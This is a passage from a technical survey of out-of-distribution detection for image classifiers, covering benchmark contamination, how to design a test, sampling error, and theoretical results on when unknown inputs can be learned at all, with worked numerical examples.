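The prediction rejection ratio also measures only that order. A system with a very inaccurate classifier can have a ratio close to 1 if its errors are easy to spot. Because Erlygin and colleagues count every rejected known input as an error, rejecting one that f would have mislabelled does not improve the ratio.

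### Benchmarks and contamination

Most papers use public test sets, usually from the OpenOOD project. *OpenOOD* (2022) divides unknowns into two kinds. Near unknowns differ from the known inputs only in their classes, while far unknowns also look obviously different. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while handwritten digits, house numbers and textures are far. The first version included 35 methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and adds a "full-spectrum" setting, in which the detector should still accept known classes when their appearance changes. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, still presents OpenOOD's CIFAR splits as the popular choice, with AUROC and the unknown-acceptance rate at 95% as measures.

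Franc and colleagues point out that more than half of the test inputs in these datasets are unknown, which is unrealistic for many uses and distorts precision and any average loss.

A more serious problem is contamination, where images in the "unknown" test set show known classes. A good detector accepts these images, and the test counts this as a failure. Suppose that a detector accepts 95% of known inputs and 10% of unknown ones, and that 20% of the supposed unknowns are really known. The measured unknown-acceptance rate is then

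0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%.

Even a perfect detector would appear to accept 19%. A developer who tries to lower this figure may make the detector reject known objects.

*In or Out?* (2023) found such contamination in the usual test sets for ImageNet and concluded that many detectors work better than people had thought. It introduced NINCO as a clean replacement. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and its creators checked each image by hand for known objects. ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set, has about 31,800 images from 637 classes. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, use NINCO as a main test set and put the older sets whose cleanness is disputed in an extended evaluation.

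*Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives the most recent comparison and adds a test set of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set. The next table shows the lowest rate at which any of the 21 detectors accepted unknown inputs on each set, with 95% of known inputs accepted.

| Test set | Lowest unknown-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 11 older sets, separately | 1.2% to 48.2% |
| Cleaned images from those sets | 12.2% |
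| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because each comes from the detector that did best on that set's test unknowns, whereas a developer has to choose one detector before seeing the unknowns. ViM did best on photographs of plants, NECO on ImageNet-OOD, and Maha++ on NINCO and the new set.

Contamination can also come from training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found a benchmark that included a training class among its unknowns. The mistake is tempting because calling a similar training class "unknown" is an easy way to make a hard test. Retraining the network without that class removed the apparent failure, and the researchers confirmed the effect with 35 newly trained networks for documents and text.

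### Designing a test

A developer can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

1. Choose some classes to serve as unknowns and remove all their examples from the training data, including the pre-training data where possible. Holding out individual images is not enough, because the network would still learn the class from the others.
2. Divide the held-out classes into a tuning group and a test group. Use only the tuning group to choose the score, μ and any weights or thresholds that need examples of unknowns.
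3. Include both near and far unknowns in the test group, and check a sample of them by hand for known objects.
4. Fix f, g and λ, then run the test once.
5. Report the known-acceptance rate, the selective risk and a separate unknown-acceptance rate for each kind of unknown. State π and the costs behind any total.

A report needs to give separate rates for near and far unknowns because an average depends on an arbitrary mixture of the two. If a detector accepts 40% of near unknowns and 2% of far ones, the average over an equal mixture is 21%. But a user will see about 36% accepted if nine-tenths of their unknowns are near, and about 6% if nine-tenths are far.

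Difficulty should also come from the classes, not from how people selected the images. ImageNet-O contains only images that networks confidently mislabel, so it is a useful stress test but a poor guide to how often networks make this mistake on ordinary unknowns. Vaze and colleagues chose the classes for their "easy" and "hard" splits by distance in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Rabinowitz and colleagues use these splits, which have 50,000 images each.

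Readers can calculate the average loss for their own circumstances from the separate rates, but not from an AUROC. Suppose g accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones, the selective risk is 4%, and the losses are those of the four-cell example. The average loss is then 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.053 for a known input and 0.2 for an unknown one. Over all inputs, it is about 0.054 if π is 1% and 0.082 if π is 20%.

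### Sampling error

A classifier g that rejects every unknown input in a small test may still accept many in use. If its true unknown-acceptance rate is u, the probability that it rejects all of 300 independent unknown inputs is (1 − u)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when u is about 1%. So after no acceptances in 300, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. If a million unknown inputs arrive in use, g could still accept up to about 10,000 of them.

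The calculation assumes independent draws, but images from the same class tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose g accepts every image from 10% of unknown classes and rejects all others. A test with ten randomly chosen classes has a 35% chance of including none of the classes that g accepts, however many images each class has. This chance falls below 5% only with at least 29 classes. Even with 64 classes, as in NINCO, g could get a perfect result and still fail completely on 4.6% of unknown classes. A thousand images from a hundred classes are therefore usually a better test than a thousand images from five.

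Testing on more images also cannot make up for testing on the wrong unknowns. The comparison in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* uses 10,000 plant photographs, so the sampling error on ViM's rate of 1.2% is only about 0.2 percentage points. On the 655 images of the new set, the sampling error is about 4 points, but the lowest rate is 65%.

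## What can be guaranteed about unknowns never seen

A test on held-out classes measures how a system treats those classes, but a developer would also like a guarantee for unknown classes that nobody has sampled. Known-class examples can't always provide one, because the best detector can change while the training data stays the same, as happened when cells B and D exchanged their shares of the unknown inputs. Fang and colleagues work out when known-class examples are enough to come close to the lowest possible risk.

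### What "learnable" means

Fang and colleagues use the word "domain" for a known distribution, an unknown distribution and a value of π taken together. The developer chooses a set of domains to prepare for and a set H of candidate functions, each of which gives every input one of K + 1 labels. A learner receives n labelled known-class examples and returns a function ĥ from H. The task is learnable if there is a learner for which

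E[R(ĥ)] ≤ (lowest R(h) for any h in H) + ε(n)

holds in every domain in the set. R is the expected loss per input in use, the expectation is over training samples, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

The definition only requires a risk close to that of the best candidate, which may itself be high, but the same ε(n) must work for every domain in the set. If π were always zero, this would be the usual definition of learnability for classifiers, and with two classes a finite VC dimension would be enough for learnability under any distribution.

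The training examples contain no information about π, so Fang and colleagues concentrate on sets of domains that include every value of π from 0 up to 1. In such a set, learnability and strong learnability are equivalent.

### The linear condition

Keep the known and unknown distributions fixed and vary only π. The learner's samples come from the same source whatever π is, so the expected R_in and R_out of its output, call them a and b, don't depend on π. Its expected risk is (1 − π)·a + π·b, which is a straight line when plotted against π. If this line approaches the lowest possible risk at every π, then the lowest possible risk must also be a straight line:

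min R_α = (1 − α)·min R_in + α·min R_out, for every α from 0 up to 1,

where each minimum is over H. This is the linear condition. It holds exactly when a single candidate can come as close as we like to the lowest R_in and the lowest R_out at the same time.

For one pair of distributions, Fang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient. If it holds, the learner can return the right candidate without looking at the data. Otherwise, no amount of data helps, even if the developer knows both distributions exactly.

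The linear condition can fail with only three possible inputs. Suppose there is one known class, whose inputs are equally likely to be 1 or 2, while unknown inputs are equally likely to be 2 or 3. Every mistake has a loss of 1. Any sensible detector accepts 1 and rejects 3, so only its decision on 2 matters. Accepting 2 gives R_in = 0 and R_out = 0.5, while rejecting it gives R_in = 0.5 and R_out = 0. R_in and R_out can each be zero, but not both at once, so the lowest overall risk is 0.5·min(π, 1 − π), whereas the linear condition requires it to be zero.

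| π | Lowest possible risk | Always accept 2 | Always reject 2 | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.25 |

Either fixed choice can be up to 0.5 worse than the best rule for the true π. Choosing between them with a fair coin limits this gap to 0.25. No other acceptance probability q does better, because the gap is (1 − q)/2 when π is 0 and approaches q/2 as π approaches 1.

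The four-cell example also violates the linear condition. The lowest R_in is 0.074, from rejecting only C, and the lowest R_out is 0, from rejecting everything. At π = 0.2 the condition requires a total of 0.8 × 0.074 = 0.0592, but the best detector has a total of 0.1092.

A developer who knows π avoids this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that when π is known, the task can be learnable even if known and unknown inputs overlap. The developer still has to find out where the unknown inputs are.

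### When known and unknown inputs overlap

Fang and colleagues prove that the failure in the three-point case is general. Suppose the set of domains includes every π, and known and unknown inputs overlap in at least one domain. If some candidates have an R_in arbitrarily close to zero in that domain, and others have an R_out arbitrarily close to zero, the task is not learnable. Where both kinds of input occur, any answer is wrong for one of them, so the lowest combined risk is above zero.

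If the set contains all possible domains, the task is unlearnable for almost every H. It fails whenever two candidates in H disagree about whether to accept some input x. In one possible domain, every input, known or unknown, equals x, and the known inputs have the label that the accepting candidate gives x. The accepting candidate then has R_in = 0 and the rejecting candidate has R_out = 0, so the linear condition fails. This domain is unlikely in practice, but a guarantee without assumptions has to cover it.

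The same detector can sometimes be best for every π even when known and unknown inputs overlap. In the four-cell example, f is wrong so often in C that rejecting C is best even without unknown inputs, so this could happen if the two kinds of input overlapped only in C. Fang and colleagues conjecture that some overlapping cases are learnable when there are several known classes. They also suggest that near unknowns may overlap with the known inputs, and call a theory of near unknowns an open question.

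Using AUROC instead of risk removes π from the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose again that known inputs are equally likely to be 1 or 2, and that unknown inputs are either all 1 or all 2. A score that ranks 1 as more suspicious has an AUROC of 0.75 if the unknown inputs are all 1, and 0.25 if they are all 2. The opposite ranking swaps these values, and a constant score gives 0.5 in both cases. Since the known examples don't show which case applies, any learner must fall at least 0.25 short of the best possible AUROC in at least one case.

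### When they do not overlap

Now suppose that known and unknown inputs never coincide. Fang and colleagues prove that the task is still not learnable for the set of all such domains if the following hold:

- for every input, at least one candidate rejects it;
- there is no limit to how many inputs a candidate can accept;
- the VC dimension of the accept-or-reject decisions is finite.

So a finite VC dimension, which makes ordinary classification learnable, is one of the conditions that together make learning fail here. It guarantees that the average loss on known examples is close to R_in for every candidate, but no sample is available to estimate R_out. It also limits how finely the candidates can separate known inputs from unknown ones. Suppose each candidate accepts a single interval of numbers, which gives a VC dimension of 2. Half of the known inputs lie between 0 and 1, the other half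 lie between 2 and 3, and every unknown input is 1.5. The interval from 0 to 3 has R_in = 0 and the interval from 0 to 1 has R_out = 0, but no interval achieves both. At π = 0.5, the lowest risk is 0.25.

Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension too. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes the task learnable for all non-overlapping domains if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a learner can accept exactly the inputs in its training sample. Such a learner never accepts an unknown input, and as the sample grows, it eventually includes every known input that occurs with any regularity.

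Digital images technically meet this condition, but this doesn't help in practice because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. If N possible inputs were equally common, a learner that accepted only those it had seen would still reject about 37% of known inputs after N examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that a richer set of candidates does not solve the problem. They let the learner return any function and take as many examples as it wants before stopping. They study detection alone, and every mistake costs 1. (They print the 0-1 loss with its sign reversed, giving 1 for a correct answer, but the proofs use the ordinary version.)

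A simplified version of their argument starts with known inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner stops after some finite number of examples and accepts, on average, a share a of the interval. There must then be a point y that it accepts with probability at least a. Now remove the known inputs from a tiny interval around y, and let every unknown input equal y. If the interval is small enough, the learner almost certainly receives no sign of the change. It still accepts y with probability of about a or more, and it still rejects a share of about 1 − a of the known inputs. Its expected risk is therefore at least about

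π·a + (1 − π)·(1 − a),

which is never below the smaller of π and 1 − π. Yet a detector that rejects only y makes no mistakes.

Garov and Chaudhuri state a weaker limit of π(1 − π), which is 0.16 when π is 0.2. The formula above gives 0.2, which is also the risk of accepting everything, so the training examples are of no use in the worst domain.

### One function for all the unknowns

Positive results require a narrower set of domains. Fang and colleagues' main requirement is compatibility, which extends the linear condition to many unknown distributions. For each known distribution in the set, a single candidate must come arbitrarily close to the lowest R_in and to the lowest R_out for every unknown distribution that may accompany it. A single candidate is needed because the learner sees the same data whichever unknowns arrive later.

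For example, suppose every candidate accepts all the numbers on one side of a cut-off, and known inputs lie between 0 and 1. Accepting everything below 2 is perfect if the unknown inputs are at 5, and accepting everything above −1 is perfect if they are at −5. No candidate is right in both cases, so compatibility fails if the set of domains includes both. Adding intervals to H restores compatibility.

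If the inputs are bounded and the set contains finitely many known distributions, compatibility is necessary and sufficient, and ε(n) can then shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. Compatibility is sufficient because, with enough examples, the learner can tell which known distribution they came from and return the candidate that suits it. Fang and colleagues consider this setting realistic because researchers design methods using a limited number of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But in the theorem, the learner can know the possible distributions behind those datasets in advance, while a developer with new data has only a sample.

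Compatibility is not enough when there are infinitely many known distributions. In the earlier example, where the known inputs have a tiny interval missing, suppose the only unknown input that can accompany each known distribution is the centre of its missing interval. A detector that accepts everything except that point is perfect, so compatibility holds, and the set of all such detectors has a VC dimension of 1. The learner still fails because it can't tell from its sample where the interval is. Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar example to refute a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that compatibility is enough when H has a finite VC dimension. They check compatibility separately for each unknown distribution, which is a weaker requirement than the full condition. Allowing only one unknown point per known distribution makes the refutation work for the full condition too.

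Fang and colleagues' other main positive result assumes a limit on how concentrated the inputs can be. The inputs must lie in a region of finite volume, and an equal mixture of known and unknown inputs must have a density between 1/b and b everywhere in that region. If each domain has a candidate that makes no mistakes in it, the task is learnable when H has a finite Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes.

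Under these assumptions, known and unknown inputs together fill the whole region, so any part without known inputs must contain unknown ones. The density of unknown inputs is at most 2b, so a detector that wrongly accepts a volume v accepts at most a share 2bv of them. Evenly spread artificial points are enough to estimate v, as in the auxiliary open-set method. The earlier example breaks the assumption because all its unknown inputs are at the single point y.

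### Accepting only what cannot be unknown

All of these results require the same ε(n) for every domain in the set, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. The developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy and confidence. In non-uniform learnability, the learner determines when to stop. It must eventually stop and reach the same accuracy with the same confidence, but the number of examples can depend on the domain and has no upper limit.

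Many of the positive results rely on one cautious procedure. It lists every domain in the set that could have produced the training sample and finds the region where each domain's unknown inputs can occur. The detector then accepts only inputs outside all of these regions. Because the true domain is on the list, the detector never accepts an unknown input, and it can err only by rejecting known ones.

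Suppose, for example, that every known input is more than a distance τ from every unknown one. Then no unknown input can lie within τ of a training example, but a point farther than τ from all of them could be unknown. The procedure therefore accepts every point within τ of a training example, which makes it the nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ.

The next table gives the results for inputs described by d numbers. "Bounded" means the developer knows a limit on the distance between any two known inputs.

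| Assumption about the domains | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs do not overlap | no | no |
| There is a gap of more than τ between them | yes | if bounded |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | yes | if bounded |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | no, if d ≥ 2 | no, if d ≥ 2 |
| The same, and the known inputs have a density | yes | no, if d ≥ 2, even if bounded |

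"Smooth" here means Hölder continuous, so the density changes by at most C·ρ^γ over a distance ρ, for constants C and γ that the developer knows. Smoothness of either the unknown or the known density can take the place of a gap between known and unknown inputs. If the unknown density is smooth, it must be zero at every known input, so it is at most C·ρ^γ within a distance ρ of any known input. Small regions around the training examples therefore contain few unknown inputs. If the known density is smooth, known inputs are rare near unknown ones, and the learner accepts only regions with enough training examples.

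If the known region is convex, the line segment between any two known inputs lies inside it. The learner can then accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. This works well in one dimension, where the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest, but it can fail badly in two. If nearly all known inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull is essentially a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the detector rejects nearly all new known inputs. Requiring the known inputs to have a density rules this out, because the edge has no area. But the inputs can still be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin strip near the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every domain.

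These results are about g alone. When known and unknown inputs do not overlap, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the developer can train g and f separately and combine them. When they do overlap, the combination can do worse than rejecting everything. In their example, two equally common known classes and the unknown class are all spread evenly between 0 and 1, and π is 0.4. The detector that is best on its own accepts everything, and f is then wrong about half of the known inputs. The total risk is 0.7, with 0.3 from misclassified known inputs and 0.4 from accepted unknowns, while rejecting everything would have a risk of 0.6.

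### How many examples a gap requires

Suppose that there is a gap of more than τ and that no two known inputs are farther apart than W. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the region that can contain known inputs into M small cubes with a diagonal of τ, where

M < (2√d · W/τ)^d.

One training example in a cube is enough for the detector to accept the whole cube. Cubes that each hold less than ε/M of the known inputs hold less than ε in total, so the learner can ignore them. The probability that n examples all miss a given larger cube is at most exp(−εn/M). By the union bound, the probability of missing any of them is at most M·exp(−εn/M). To bring this down to δ, the learner needs

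n = (M/ε) · ln(M/δ).

The published formula has ε in place of δ inside the logarithm. The table below uses ε = δ = 0.05, so the two versions agree, and assumes that W is twice τ.

| Dimensions d | Cubes M, at most | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 350 |
| 2 | 32 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 333 | 59,000 |
| 5 | 57,000 | 16 million |
| 10 | 105 billion | 60 trillion |

These are upper limits, and only cubes that contain known inputs matter. If the features of real images lie close to a surface with few dimensions, far fewer examples may be enough. But in general, no learner can avoid needing a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. A cube with sides slightly longer than τ has 2^d corners, all more than τ apart, and each could hold either known or unknown inputs regardless of the others. Garov and Chaudhuri use a "no free lunch" argument to show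 that if the number of examples is a third of the number of corners, any learner has an expected risk of at least min(π, (1 − π)/2) in some domain. In 30 dimensions, 358 million examples are therefore not enough to guarantee a lower risk. With π = 0.2, the learner could again do just as well by accepting everything.

The developer also needs to know τ, but can't determine it from known-class examples because it depends on where the unknown inputs are. If the assumed τ is larger than the real gap, the detector may accept unknown inputs. Choosing a smaller τ is safe, but halving it multiplies the limit on M by 2^d, or 1,024 in ten dimensions.

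### Why detectors still work on benchmarks

Many detectors do reasonably well on public test sets despite these impossibility results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the data in these tests have helpful properties, such as a gap between known and unknown inputs in a trained network's features. This is plausible for far unknowns and fits the earlier comparison of 21 ImageNet detectors, in which the best results were far better for plant photographs than for images from ImageNet's own validation data. However, Garov and Chaudhuri's example of a well-separated benchmark is ImageNet with ImageNet-O as the unknowns, a strange choice because networks confidently mislabel those images.

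They also point out that the theory measures risk in the worst domain, whereas no adversary picks the unknowns in a benchmark. The average risk over possible unknowns could be much lower. But averaging R_out over several unknown distributions is the same as computing it for their mixture. To use an average, the developer has to say how likely each kind of unknown is, which amounts to choosing a P_out. This may be reasonable, but it replaces a guarantee about all unknowns with an assumption about typical ones.

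Non-uniform learnability explains less, because it describes a learner that keeps collecting examples until it has enough, while a benchmark provides a fixed training set. Good results on the benchmark would still require that set to be large enough for the domain. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their theory generally falls short of explaining why detectors succeed across different applications.

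Theoretical guarantees can also concern the density of known inputs rather than the unknown inputs. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that the features of each known class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. They prove that their score, GEM, then ranks inputs exactly as the density of known inputs does. A threshold on that density, which they call the "ideal classifier", is the best detector only for some distributions of unknown inputs, such as a uniform one.

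Their experiments used thresholds that accept 95% of known inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, GEM accepted 57.0% of unknown inputs and energy accepted 73.6%. With CIFAR-10, GEM accepted 37.2% and energy accepted 33.0%. The Mahalanobis distance, which does not match the density exactly under the same assumption, performed almost identically to GEM on both datasets.

Unlabelled inputs from actual use can allow stronger guarantees. Fang and colleagues mention PQ learning, a theory in which the learner receives the test inputs during training. The discussion of thresholds describes a guarantee on the unknown-acceptance rate from mixed data. That guarantee also relies on unlabelled inputs from use, so it does not cover a class that first appears after those inputs were collected.
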